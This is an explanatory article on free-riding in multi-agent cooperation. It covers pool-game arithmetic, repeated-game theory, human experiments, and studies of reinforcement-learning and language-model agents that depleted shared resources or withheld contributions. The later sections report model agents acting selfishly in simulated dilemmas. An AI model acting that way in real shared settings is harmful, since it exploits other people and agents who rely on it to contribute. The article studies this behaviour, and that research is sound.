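# Free-riding in long-run multi-agent cooperation and the incentive designs meant to prevent it

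## What is free-riding, and when does it harm a group?

Free-riding means benefiting from what others provide while contributing little or nothing to it. A resident who never pays into the fund for a shared roof stays as dry as the neighbours who do. Economists and political scientists have long studied the problem in people, firms and states. Computer scientists now study it in artificial agents, because these agents increasingly work in groups and share computing power, data or money.

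When the residents of a building share the cost of a roof, one person's refusal to pay seldom leaves the building without one. But every resident can reason the same way: if the others pay, the roof is free, and if they don't, one more share won't be enough to buy it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025), Garrett Cullity distinguishes two results of this reasoning. Some members may pay while the rest benefit without paying, or nobody pays and the good is never produced. In the second case, strictly speaking, nobody is free-riding, but research on simulated agents tends to use the term for both.

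Game theorists call a situation a social dilemma when each agent gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if none do. With many agents, it takes two main forms. In one, the members have to give something up to produce a good, and they produce too little of it. In the other, the good already exists, and they take too much.

The standard account of underprovision comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It defines a public good as one that a group cannot feasibly withhold from any member once one member has it. National defence is the usual example. Olson argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act to achieve a shared goal, even when they agree on it completely, unless somebody coerces them or offers each of them a separate private inducement. Many social scientists of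 the time had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson's test case was the state, since no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite the force of patriotism. Small groups were a partial exception, because one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to cover the cost of providing the good.

A fishery or a pasture is just as hard to close off, but what one user takes is gone for the others. This is a common-pool resource, a shared stock that each agent can draw on and that overuse destroys. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made it famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which imagines a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to an open pasture. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from selling the animal, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so the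 owner bears only a fraction of −1. The herdsman therefore adds the animal, and the others do the same, until the grass fails. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom objected in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many real communities had sustained such resources for a long time under their own rules, without state control or private ownership.

### The arithmetic of a shared pool

Experimenters study public goods with a simple game. Each of *n* agents receives an endowment *e* and puts some part of it, *c*, into a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor *r* and divides the result equally, whoever contributed. Agent *i* therefore ends the round with

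payoff of *i* = (*e* − *c*ᵢ) + (*r* / *n*) × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a version of this game with seven language-model agents, 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Their full design also gives agents tokens to reward and punish other members, but the payoffs are simpler to calculate without that stage.

If all seven agents contribute everything, the pool of 140 tokens grows to 224 and each agent receives 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If six contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool of 120 grows to 192 and each agent receives about 27.4. The free-rider also kept its original 20 tokens, so it ends with about 47.4.

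| Agents contributing all 20 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32.0 | – | 224 |
| 6 | 27.4 | 47.4 | 212 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 38.3 | 188 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 24.6 | 152 |
| 0 | – | 20.0 | 140 |

An agent is tempted to free-ride because it loses by contributing, whatever the others do. Each token it puts in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens, and it gets back a seventh of that, about 0.229. This figure, the multiplier divided by the group size, is the marginal return. The agent loses about 0.771 tokens and the six others gain about 1.371 between them, so the group gains 0.6. An agent that contributes its whole endowment gives up about 15.4 tokens whether everyone else contributes (it ends with 32 instead of 47.4) or nobody else does (4.6 instead of 20).

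The pool game is a social dilemma only when 1 < *r* < *n*, where *r* is the multiplier and *n* is the group size (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026, *When Transparency Backfires*). If *r* is below 1, the pool returns less than members put in, so the group is richer if they keep their tokens. If *r* is above *n*, each token contributed returns more than one token to its giver, so self-interest is enough to fill the pool. Between those limits, an agent gains by keeping a token, but the group loses *r* − 1 tokens for each one kept.

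In the seven-agent game, a group can tolerate a lone free-rider fairly well. The group's total falls from 224 tokens to 212, and the six contributors still get more than the 20 tokens each they would have if nobody contributed. With three free-riders, the four remaining contributors get only 18.3 tokens each, which is less than that. Much of the damage from a free-rider therefore depends on whether the others keep contributing.

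For a common-pool resource, the harm from free-riding depends on the state of the stock. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, where whatever remains at the end of the month doubles, up to that limit. Five fishers can take 10 tons each from a full lake indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. If four of them take only 5 tons each, the fifth can take 30 without shrinking the stock. That may be unfair, but overuse begins only when the total catch from a full lake exceeds 50 tons.

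### Equilibrium, policy and reward

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. When the seven agents play a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is for all of them to contribute nothing. An equilibrium is stable, but it may be bad for everyone. Here it leaves each agent with 20 tokens, even though another outcome, which is not stable, would give each of them 32.

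Games with several moves need a stricter concept than Nash equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that an agent would not carry out. Suppose one agent announces that it will spend 10 tokens to impose a ruinous fine on anybody who withholds. If the others believe this, they contribute, and the agent never has to spend the tokens. But if somebody withholds in the last round anyway, imposing the fine would cost the announcer 10 tokens and bring it no benefit, so a self-interested agent would not do it. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring that no agent can gain by deviating at any point in the game, including after someone has already deviated. This requirement matters most when the same agents interact repeatedly and can base their actions on earlier rounds.

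In computer science, an agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes, roughly what a game theorist calls a strategy. Its reward is the number it receives after acting, measured in tokens in the pool game. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets the weight of later rewards. At 0.95, a token next round counts for 0.95 of a token now.

Researchers in this field use "agent" for two quite different kinds of program. One is the reinforcement-learning agent, which usually starts with a more or less random policy and plays a very large number of rounds while an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by higher reward become more frequent. If the reward is the agent's own tokens, training pushes it towards keeping them, whether or not it in any sense understands the game. These agents are often placed in sequential social dilemmas, which are small simulated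 worlds where agents have to learn a series of many moves to cooperate. In Clean Up, apples grow only while somebody cleans a river, and cleaning itself earns no reward. In Commons Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so if one agent strips a patch, no more apples grow there for anyone.

A prompted language model is trained before the game begins, mostly on text unrelated to it. A researcher describes the rules, usually adds a record of earlier rounds, and takes the model's written answer as its move. A prompt from *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) is typical. The game has ten agents and a multiplier of 5, which gives a marginal return of 0.5, and the model must reply with a whole number from 0 to 20 and a reason of at most twelve words.

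Nothing in a model of this kind changes because it earned 47 tokens instead of 32, so experimenters have to find out whether it tries to maximise them at all. The prompt's wording can also influence how it plays. That same prompt includes a reminder that the group earns more when contributions are high, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any hint of what the agents should aim for. While a contribution of zero from a trained agent is evidence about the incentives it trained under, the same contribution from a prompted model is evidence about the model and the prompt together.

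### What can pass for free-riding

A group's shared pool or lake can end up empty even when nobody was free-riding. The remedy depends on the cause, so it is worth finding out what the cause was.

One possible cause is a failure to coordinate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, two people who agree to meet at "the cathedral" but go to different cathedrals both want the same thing. They lack information, and a single message would fix the problem. In the seven-agent game, a message about what the others will do would not change an agent's best choice, which is to withhold in every case.

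Games with a threshold lie in between. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes one, the collective risk dilemma, alongside a public goods game and a common-pool resource. Suppose the seven agents will probably lose everything they have kept unless they raise 70 tokens together. An agent that expects 60 from the others is better off adding the last 10, but one that expects nothing from them would waste any tokens it gave. Everyone giving 10 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone giving nothing. Distrust alone can keep a group from giving anything, although each agent would also like the others to give more than their share.

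Agents may also misjudge the resource. If one fisher takes 20 tons from the full lake while the other four take 10 each, the remaining 40 tons grow to 80, and from then on the five can take only 8 tons each without shrinking the stock further. The greedy fisher gains 10 tons once but loses 2 every month afterwards, so it is behind by the sixth month after the large catch. If the season is long enough and the others keep to the sustainable catch, overfishing is a mistake even for a selfish fisher. Piatti and colleagues traced most of the collapses in their simulations to errors of this sort, in which the models failed to work out how their catches would affect the group over time.

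More recent models have shown a similar pattern. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) let four copies of a model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) draw on a shared energy reserve that replenishes itself. They calculated that purely self-interested optimisers with a discount factor of 0.95 would have kept the reserve going, but the language models ran it down once demand exceeded what it could replace. Under the harsher scarcity, its average level fell below the point of fastest replenishment between rounds 5 and 7. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a coordination failure, in a wider sense than in the cathedral example, and compare the models to impatient optimisers. That comparison describes only how the reserve changed, so the models may have misjudged the regrowth or given later rounds little weight. Either way, textbook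 free-riding by patient agents describes their behaviour poorly.

Experimenters can check whether agents understand their incentives by asking which action pays them more and then watching what they do. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports such a test, using a game where an agent either keeps a small reward or gives it up and pays a fee to uncover a danger facing another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both identified the better-paying action every time. Sol followed its own payoff almost exactly, never helping when its share of the team's gain fell just short of the cost. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, so knowing which action pays more evidently does little to determine whether an agent will help others at its own expense.

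Idleness in a team is the hardest case to classify, because only some of it is free-riding. Malenfant's game builds on the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of teams, in which effort can be worth more to the team than it costs but not be worthwhile for the member, who bears the whole cost and receives only a share of the output. The pool game has this structure: a token costs the giver 1 and produces 1.6 for the group, but the giver's one-seventh share is only 0.229. In many teams of learning agents, however, every member receives the same reward, which is the whole team's score with all costs counted. An agent that idles there hurts itself exactly as much as it hurts its teammates, so there is no conflict of interest. It may still idle because it fails to learn what its own actions are worth, since the shared score also depends on everything the others do and carries little information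 about any one agent's contribution.

A member who contributes nothing to one task is not necessarily free-riding, since the team may have divided the work. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of five language-model agents in an extended version of Clean Up. Over successive trials, nearly every model's teams left the cleaning to fewer members. To tell specialisation from free-riding, the study also looked at each team's total cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B kept both their cleaning and their earnings high, as one would expect from a division of labour. Teams of GPT-6-Sol cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which looks like free-riding. A rise in the number of members who clean does not necessarily show less free-riding either. In teams of the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the cleaning spread to more members over time, apparently because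 the agents were slow to learn how the cleaning tools worked.

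## Why does a shared future not stop free-riding by itself?

In a single round of the pool game, each of the seven agents does best by keeping its tokens. If they will play again, each can base its next contribution on what the others just did, so an agent that withholds tokens now may lose the others' contributions later. Game theorists have known since the 1950s that this can be enough to sustain full cooperation among entirely selfish players, a result they call the folk theorem.

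The version of the folk theorem needed here, published by the economist James Friedman in 1971, concerns outcomes that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the single round. Full contribution is one such outcome, since it gives each agent 32 tokens a round, compared with 20 when nobody contributes. If the players give enough weight to later rounds, the repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which such an outcome occurs every round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares several ways of getting language models to cooperate, uses this property as its standard for what counts as a cooperation mechanism. But the theorem establishes only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, not that agents will end up in it.

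### How likely does another round have to be?

In the simplest cooperative equilibrium, every agent contributes all 20 tokens each round until someone defects, after which they all contribute nothing forever. The threat to stop contributing is credible because, once the others have stopped, an agent that contributes alone ends the round with 4.6 tokens instead of 20.

Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance after each round that another one follows. An agent that withholds while the other six contribute gets 47.4 tokens instead of 32, a gain of about 15.4. In every later round it gets 20 instead of 32, a loss of 12. The expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), so the agent does at least as well by contributing if

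12 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 15.4

This holds when δ is at least 0.5625, so in theory the seven agents only have to expect about 1.3 more rounds.

For a group of *n* agents with endowment *e* and multiplier *r*, the one-time gain from withholding is *e*(1 − *r*/*n*) and the loss in each later round is *e*(*r* − 1). The endowment cancels out, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (*n* − *r*) / (*r*(*n* − 1))

With the multiplier fixed at 1.6, this threshold rises with group size but never exceeds 1/*r*, or 0.625. It is 0.25 for two agents, 0.5 for four, 0.5625 for seven and 0.621 for a hundred. In a group of any size, an agent can't gain more than its own 20 tokens by withholding, and it loses 12 in every later round. If the marginal return stays fixed instead, the multiplier grows with the group and cooperation becomes easier to sustain. Seventy agents with the same marginal return of 0.229 would need a continuation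 probability of only about 0.05.

Size alone therefore doesn't prevent cooperation. But the calculation assumes that nobody knows when the game will end, that everyone sees exactly whether anyone has withheld, and that all agents follow the same rule and expect the others to do so.

### A known last round

Suppose the seven agents know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, there are no later rounds for their choices to affect, so each agent keeps its tokens. In the ninth, they all know that nobody will contribute in the tenth whatever they do now, so they keep their tokens again. The same argument applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It works as well for a thousand rounds as for ten, and the agents need to know only an upper limit on the number of rounds, not the exact number. This is why Tewolde and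 colleagues decide after each round, by the equivalent of a biased coin flip, whether their language models will play another.

Few people find the conclusion believable for a game of a thousand rounds, and it depends on a strong assumption. Each agent must be sure that the others are selfish and will reason this way, and that the others are sure of this too. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt can change the result. In their two-player prisoner's dilemma, if a player thinks there is a small chance that the other is a committed reciprocator, even selfish players may cooperate until shortly before the end, because each benefits from maintaining that belief. How artificial agents treat a last round is less clear. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that open-weight Qwen 2.5 models ignored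 it, but cites a benchmark in which other models stopped cooperating in the last round.

### Mistakes, hidden contributions and large groups

An agent that sees only the total in the pool, and not who contributed what, can still enforce cooperation. If all seven contribute, the pool holds 140 tokens. Any smaller amount means that somebody withheld, and an agent can threaten to stop contributing for good without knowing who it was. Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, studied fund drives, such as one for a university building, in which donors see only the total the others have given so far. They found that if the drive lasts for enough periods and the donors are patient, there are equilibria in which they complete the project.

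Cooperation is harder to sustain when the total can fall short by accident. Suppose that each agent that means to contribute accidentally keeps its tokens in 1% of rounds, and that the others can't distinguish this from a deliberate defection. Under the drastic rule, the first accident ends cooperation for good. The probability that all seven agents get through a round without an accident is 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. Contributing is now worth less, because future cooperation may end anyway. For cooperation to hold, the continuation probability δ multiplied by 0.99ⁿ has to reach the threshold that applied without accidents, so seven agents need a δ of about 0.60 instead of 0.5625. In a group of 49, the chance of a round without accidents is 0.611 and the threshold is 0.617, so no continuation probability is high enough.

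A more forgiving rule would avoid some of these collapses, but it would also weaken the deterrent. If the group stops contributing for only a few rounds, a defector loses less. If the group overlooks one missing contribution per round, an agent can withhold its own without being punished whenever everyone else contributes.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, identified a related problem in 1988. In their model, groups form at random from a population that includes free-riders and reciprocators. Reciprocators cooperate as long as a required number of the other members did so in the previous round. If they require everyone else to cooperate, nobody can exploit them for long, but a single free-rider ends cooperation. If 90% of the population are reciprocators, a random group of seven consists entirely of reciprocators 48% of the time, but a random group of 50 does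 so only about once in 200. If reciprocators require fewer cooperators, cooperation survives some free-riders, who profit from it and spread. Boyd and Richerson concluded that the conditions under which reciprocity can evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow. This is compatible with the threshold of 0.625, because that threshold applies to a group whose members all follow the rule already, while Boyd and Richerson studied how such a group could come about.

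Withholding contributions is also a poorly targeted punishment in large groups. If an agent in the seven-agent game keeps its 20 tokens to punish one free-rider, the free-rider loses about 4.6 tokens, but so does each of the five other agents. In a two-player game, only the free-rider would be harmed. The punisher also earns 15.4 tokens more than if it had contributed, just as a free-rider would, so the others may well mistake it for one and withhold in turn.

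Even when the culprit is known, the group may not want to carry out the threat. If one agent never contributes again, the other six still get 27.4 tokens each if they keep contributing, but only 20 if they all stop. If the agents foresee that the group will therefore carry on, the threat no longer deters anyone. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out such a threat, because it requires only that no agent can gain by deviating alone, and here the six would have to resume contributing together.

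### Too many equilibria

Contributing nothing in every round is also a subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, whatever the continuation probability. A player has no selfish reason to contribute if the others never respond to contributions.

In some equilibria, most of the group supports a permanent free-rider. Suppose that six agents contribute everything, the seventh never contributes, and the six will all stop for good if any one of them does. Each of the six gets 27.4 tokens a round. An agent that stopped would gain 15.4 tokens once and lose 7.4 in every later round, so it does at least as well by continuing if δ is at least 0.675. If δ is 0.85, five agents can support two free-riders in the same way. A long future can therefore sustain free-riding as well as prevent it, and each agent would prefer to be the free-rider.

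Repetition turns the social dilemma partly into a coordination problem. An agent has a reason to contribute if it expects the others to reciprocate, but not if it expects them to withhold whatever it does. The folk theorem gives no grounds for choosing between these expectations. In addition, learning agents that start from random play may never discover a reciprocal strategy.

### When contributions build up a stock

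Each round of the pool game starts with an empty pool, but many real public goods, such as roads, parks and defences, last for years and are built up over time. This gives people another reason to free-ride. Under reciprocity, one agent's contribution today encourages the others to contribute tomorrow, but when contributions add to a lasting stock, they can also discourage others, because the larger the stock, the less they need to add. Fershtman and Nitzan (1991), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, showed that free-riding gets worse when players can observe the stock and base their contributions on it. Unless they can commit in advance, they free-ride on one another's future contributions as well as current ones.

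Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, studied this effect in theory and in the laboratory. In their model, each of *n* players receives an income every period and divides it between private consumption and a public stock *g*, which doesn't wear out. A unit of consumption is worth 1 to the player, and the stock gives every player α√*g* each period, where α is a constant. In the reversible version of the game, players can also take out their share of the stock and consume it, much as a country could sell a museum's paintings. In the irreversible version, they can't take anything out, as with a bridge.

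Suppose first that players look only at the size of the stock and ignore who did what. Game theorists call an equilibrium of this kind a Markov equilibrium. A player keeps adding to the stock until one more unit returns no more than the 1 it costs. That unit yields α/(2√*g*) per player in each period while it stays in the stock. The table shows where the stock settles with the experiment's settings, α = 4 and a discount factor δ of 0.75.

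| Who decides | What one more unit returns | Final stock | Three players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner acting for the whole group | *n* × α/(2√*g*) in every period | (α*n* / 2(1 − δ))² | 576 | 1,600 |
| Each player, irreversible stock | α/(2√*g*) in every period | (α / 2(1 − δ))² | 64 | 64 |
| Each player, reversible stock | α/(2√*g*) once, then δ/*n* | (α*n* / 2(*n* − δ))² | 7.1 | 5.5 |

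The reversible stock is so small because the players always bring it back to the same level. If one player adds an extra unit, the group invests less or withdraws more in the next period. The unit is then split equally as private consumption, so the player who added it gets back only 1/*n*. When the stock is irreversible, the contribution can't be turned back into consumption, but each player still ignores the benefit to the others.

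If players also respond to past behaviour, the prediction reverses, and the reversible stock should lead to more investment. Players can threaten to draw it down after a defection, and in the experiment's groups of three this threat could sustain 520 of the ideal 576 units. With an irreversible stock, they can only threaten to stop adding to it, and no equilibrium achieves the ideal path.

Battaglini and colleagues had 129 students at Caltech and Columbia invest in a shared stock in groups of three or five. In one version of the game, players could withdraw what had been invested; in the other, investments were irreversible. After each period, a die roll determined whether the game continued, with a probability of 0.75. After about ten periods, the median reversible stock was 16 units in the groups of three and 26 in the groups of five, while the irreversible stocks had reached 306 and 350.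 Groups that invested everything from the start would have had 576 and 800. Players with a reversible stock began by investing far more than the Markov equilibrium predicts, but then took much of it back. Withdrawals made up 28% of all decisions in the groups of three and 36% in the groups of five.

This is strong evidence against treating the folk theorem as a prediction. Players in the reversible game had enough of a future to sustain nearly the ideal stock, but they finished with about 2% of it. Players invested more after the others had invested more, and less after a round of very unequal contributions, possibly to punish shirkers. In the reversible game, though, this achieved little. Part of the reason may be that reciprocal strategies are hard to work out when players have many options. Battaglini and colleagues point to a 2016 experiment by Vespa on a shared resource, which suggested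 that people could cooperate when they had two possible actions but not when they had three. Preventing withdrawals did help, and the stock was more than ten times as large when players could not make them.

### Why people's contributions fall

In ordinary pool games, where nothing carries over between rounds, people typically contribute 40–60% of the optimum in the first rounds and 10–20% after ten, according to Battaglini and colleagues. Many of these experiments announce the number of rounds in advance, and some also reshuffle the groups after each round. Selfish and fully rational players would contribute nothing from the start under these conditions, so researchers have had to explain both why people contribute and why they contribute less over time.

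One leading explanation is conditional cooperation, the willingness to contribute if others do. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 students play ten rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Each student had 20 tokens, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. In a separate task, the students stated how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. About 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% would never contribute. Another 12% raised their contributions along with the others' up to a point and then lowered them.

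Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations suggest that free-riders sped up the decline by disappointing everyone else, but did not cause it. Most people who match the contributions of others do so incompletely. The average student was willing to contribute 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token in the others' average contribution. If a group of such people, with no free-riders, started at 8 tokens, as the students did on average, and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, they would give 4.4 tokens in the second round, 2.8 in the third and 2.1 in the fourth, and would end up near 1.7. If they matched each other exactly, contributions would stay at 8. The students' actual contributions fell more slowly than in this example because they revised their expectations gradually.

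The rival explanation is that people misunderstand the game at first and contribute less as they learn which choices earn them more. James Andreoni challenged this in 1988 when he found that contributions recovered after the experiment was restarted. People who had simply learned to free-ride would have had no reason to start contributing again. But Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divide into the same types when they play with computers. Since a computer can't benefit from a contribution, a preference for fairness is an unlikely reason to match what it gives.

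The two accounts are difficult to separate because participants usually see both the others' contributions and their own earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, varied this information in an experiment with 616 participants, who played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. Contributions fell from 49% of the endowment to 18% among participants who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only the others' contributions. The decline was 1.5 percentage points per round faster when participants saw both than when they saw only contributions, even though anyone who understood the rules could have calculated the earnings. Before the main game, 82% of the participants had also put tokens into a pool that they shared only with computers, which cost them money and helped nobody.

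These results are strong evidence that confusion and learning play a large part. Burton-Chellew and West (2021) reached the same conclusion from 237 published games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. The evidence against conditional cooperation is weaker. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster among people who saw the others' contributions than among people who saw nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 21 groups played without any information, and the confidence interval includes differences of more than two points per round.

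Other researchers have tried to remove the confusion and see whether people still contribute. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required participants to answer a quiz about the incentives correctly before starting. By their measure, no more than 4% then misunderstood the game, and they concluded that contributions to a pool shared with other people mainly reflect social preferences. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of participants in the second of the two experiments still answered incorrectly when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others give. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang, Li and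 colleagues had no comparison group with a shorter quiz.

*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports a more direct test, in which some participants were told explicitly which strategies maximise their own income and which maximise the group's. If people contributed mainly because they didn't know which strategies paid more, this information should have reduced their contributions, but it had no statistically significant effect. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, also found that simple learning can't produce the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

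Most plausibly, both processes are at work, and the balance between them probably varies with the instructions and feedback. They also reinforce each other. When some members learn that keeping their tokens pays better, conditional cooperators see contributions fall and reduce their own, even if they understood the game from the beginning.

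## Do simulated agents free-ride when nothing prevents it?

Reinforcement-learning agents trained only on their own rewards usually free-ride, and they can ruin a shared resource within one simulated month. Groups of language models often ruin shared resources too, but it is harder to tell whether selfishness is the cause.

### Cooperation as learned behaviour

In the pool game, an agent cooperates by naming a number, but someone who maintains a canal or spares a fish stock has to do so competently for a long time. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore treated cooperation as a property of a whole policy rather than a single action, and named games of this kind sequential social dilemmas.

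In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. A collected apple reappears after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent that takes two hits has to leave the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but it can give the shooter time alone with the apples. The researchers counted frequent firing as defection and peaceful picking as cooperation.

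Each agent learned independently, treating the other as part of its surroundings. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired at each other more often when apples were scarcer or when a hit kept the rival out for longer.

To find out whether Gathering was a dilemma, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies from the mild settings and aggressive ones from the harsh settings, paired them in every combination and averaged the scores. Most of the dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which an agent scored more by being aggressive whether its opponent was peaceful or aggressive, but two peaceful agents scored more than two aggressive ones.

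Aggression over apples isn't quite free-riding, since neither agent provides anything for the other to enjoy. In the theory of repeated games, patience makes cooperation easier to sustain, but in Gathering, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more, probably because chasing off a rival takes time now and yields extra apples only later. Agents with larger neural networks also defected more, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one catches the prey. Hunting together was the harder skill, and larger networks cooperated more. Both games can produce the same prisoner's dilemma, so the payoffs alone don't determine what agents will learn.

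### Cleanup and Harvest

Two later games, Cleanup and Harvest, come closer to ordinary free-riding. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced five-player versions of both, the forerunners of the Clean Up and Commons Harvest games described earlier.

Cleanup is a public goods game. Apples grow in a field, and waste collects in a river some distance away. At each step there is a 50% chance of new waste, until it covers 40% of the river. Apples appear more slowly as waste builds up, and none appear once it reaches 40%. Every episode starts at that level, so no agent can eat until one has cleaned. An agent that cleans has to leave the field, while the others can stay among the apples.

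In Harvest, the apples are a common-pool resource. An empty spot with at least three apples nearby has a 5% chance per step of growing a new one, so it stays empty for about 20 steps on average. With one apple nearby, the chance is 0.5% and the average wait is 200 steps. With none, the chance is zero for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

Hughes and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to show that both games are dilemmas. These diagrams plot what an agent earns by cooperating and what it earns by defecting against the number of other agents that cooperate. In the seven-agent pool game, a contributor's earnings rise from 4.6 tokens when nobody else contributes to 32 when everybody does. A free-rider's earnings rise from 20 to 47.4 over the same range, always 15.4 tokens more than a contributor's.

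By their definition, a game is a sequential social dilemma if its diagram meets three conditions:

- Each agent earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.
- A cooperator earns more when all cooperate than when the others exploit it.
- Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate ("fear"), when many do ("greed"), or in both cases.

This is looser than the usual definition of a social dilemma, in which defecting gives an agent more reward whatever the others do. The difference matters in Cleanup, where an agent will get no apples if the others never clean the river and it doesn't clean the river itself.

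The games are too complex for a formula to give the payoffs, so Hughes and colleagues measured them. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse patches. They then trained groups with different numbers of cooperators, compared the earnings, and found that both games met the conditions for a social dilemma.

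### Why ordinary learners fail

When Hughes and colleagues trained five ordinary agents without these restrictions, the agents failed to find a good outcome for the group in either game. Each agent learned independently from the apples it collected. Agents could punish one another with a beam that took 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, but this was not enough.

One reason is that an agent gets its apple at once by staying in the field, whereas the damage from a dirty river appears later, when apples fail to grow. The learning algorithm has to connect a shortage with a choice made many steps earlier, while four other agents are also changing their behaviour. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if defecting is the best choice in the short run. They also found direct evidence that timing matters. An extra penalty for earning more than the others helped agents in Cleanup,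 but not when it came late.

The other reason, as in the pool game, is that all five agents share the damage. Even an agent that could foresee every consequence of staying in the field would bear only part of that damage.

Independent learners also fail in a much simpler world. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) trained five of them on the 100-ton lake described earlier, with a choice of eight catches from 0 to 50 tons. After a million training steps, the agents requested about 48 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month, getting 20 tons each on average. If each had taken 10 tons a month, each would have caught 120 tons in a year. Groups of 200, with a proportionally larger lake, did the same.

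Some of this may be due to the training method. The learners chose at random half of the time to try out different catches. Even if four of them had already learned to take 10 tons, their random choices would have brought their combined catch to about 62 tons a month on average, and the fish stock would have shrunk whatever the fifth agent did. An agent has little chance to learn the benefit of restraint under those conditions. The amount of random choice mattered for another group, which Bharadwaj and colleagues rewarded with the team's average catch. These agents barely fished when half their choices were random, but caught 113 tons each when a tenth were.

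### Language models at the lake

The lake comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues built for language models. Five copies of the same model each play a fisher, and their instructions give the rules without encouraging cooperation or greed.

At the start of each month, every agent privately decides how many tons of fish to catch. The simulation carries out all five decisions at once and reveals each agent's catch. The agents then talk freely in ordinary language, after which the remaining fish double. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. Otherwise the game lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic, one with sheep on a pasture and one with factories that pollute a river.

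Piatti and colleagues ran each scenario five times per model. Only five of the models in their main comparison, all from 2024 or earlier, ever kept a resource going for the full year.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average total catch per agent (ideal: 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
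| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0 of 15 | 1.0–1.8 | 20.0–24.0 |

Few of these collapses look like free-riding. In many of the failed groups, the agents took similar amounts, so there was no restrained majority for a free-rider to exploit. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without a group, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Scores on this test explained 92% of the variation between models in how long their groups survived.

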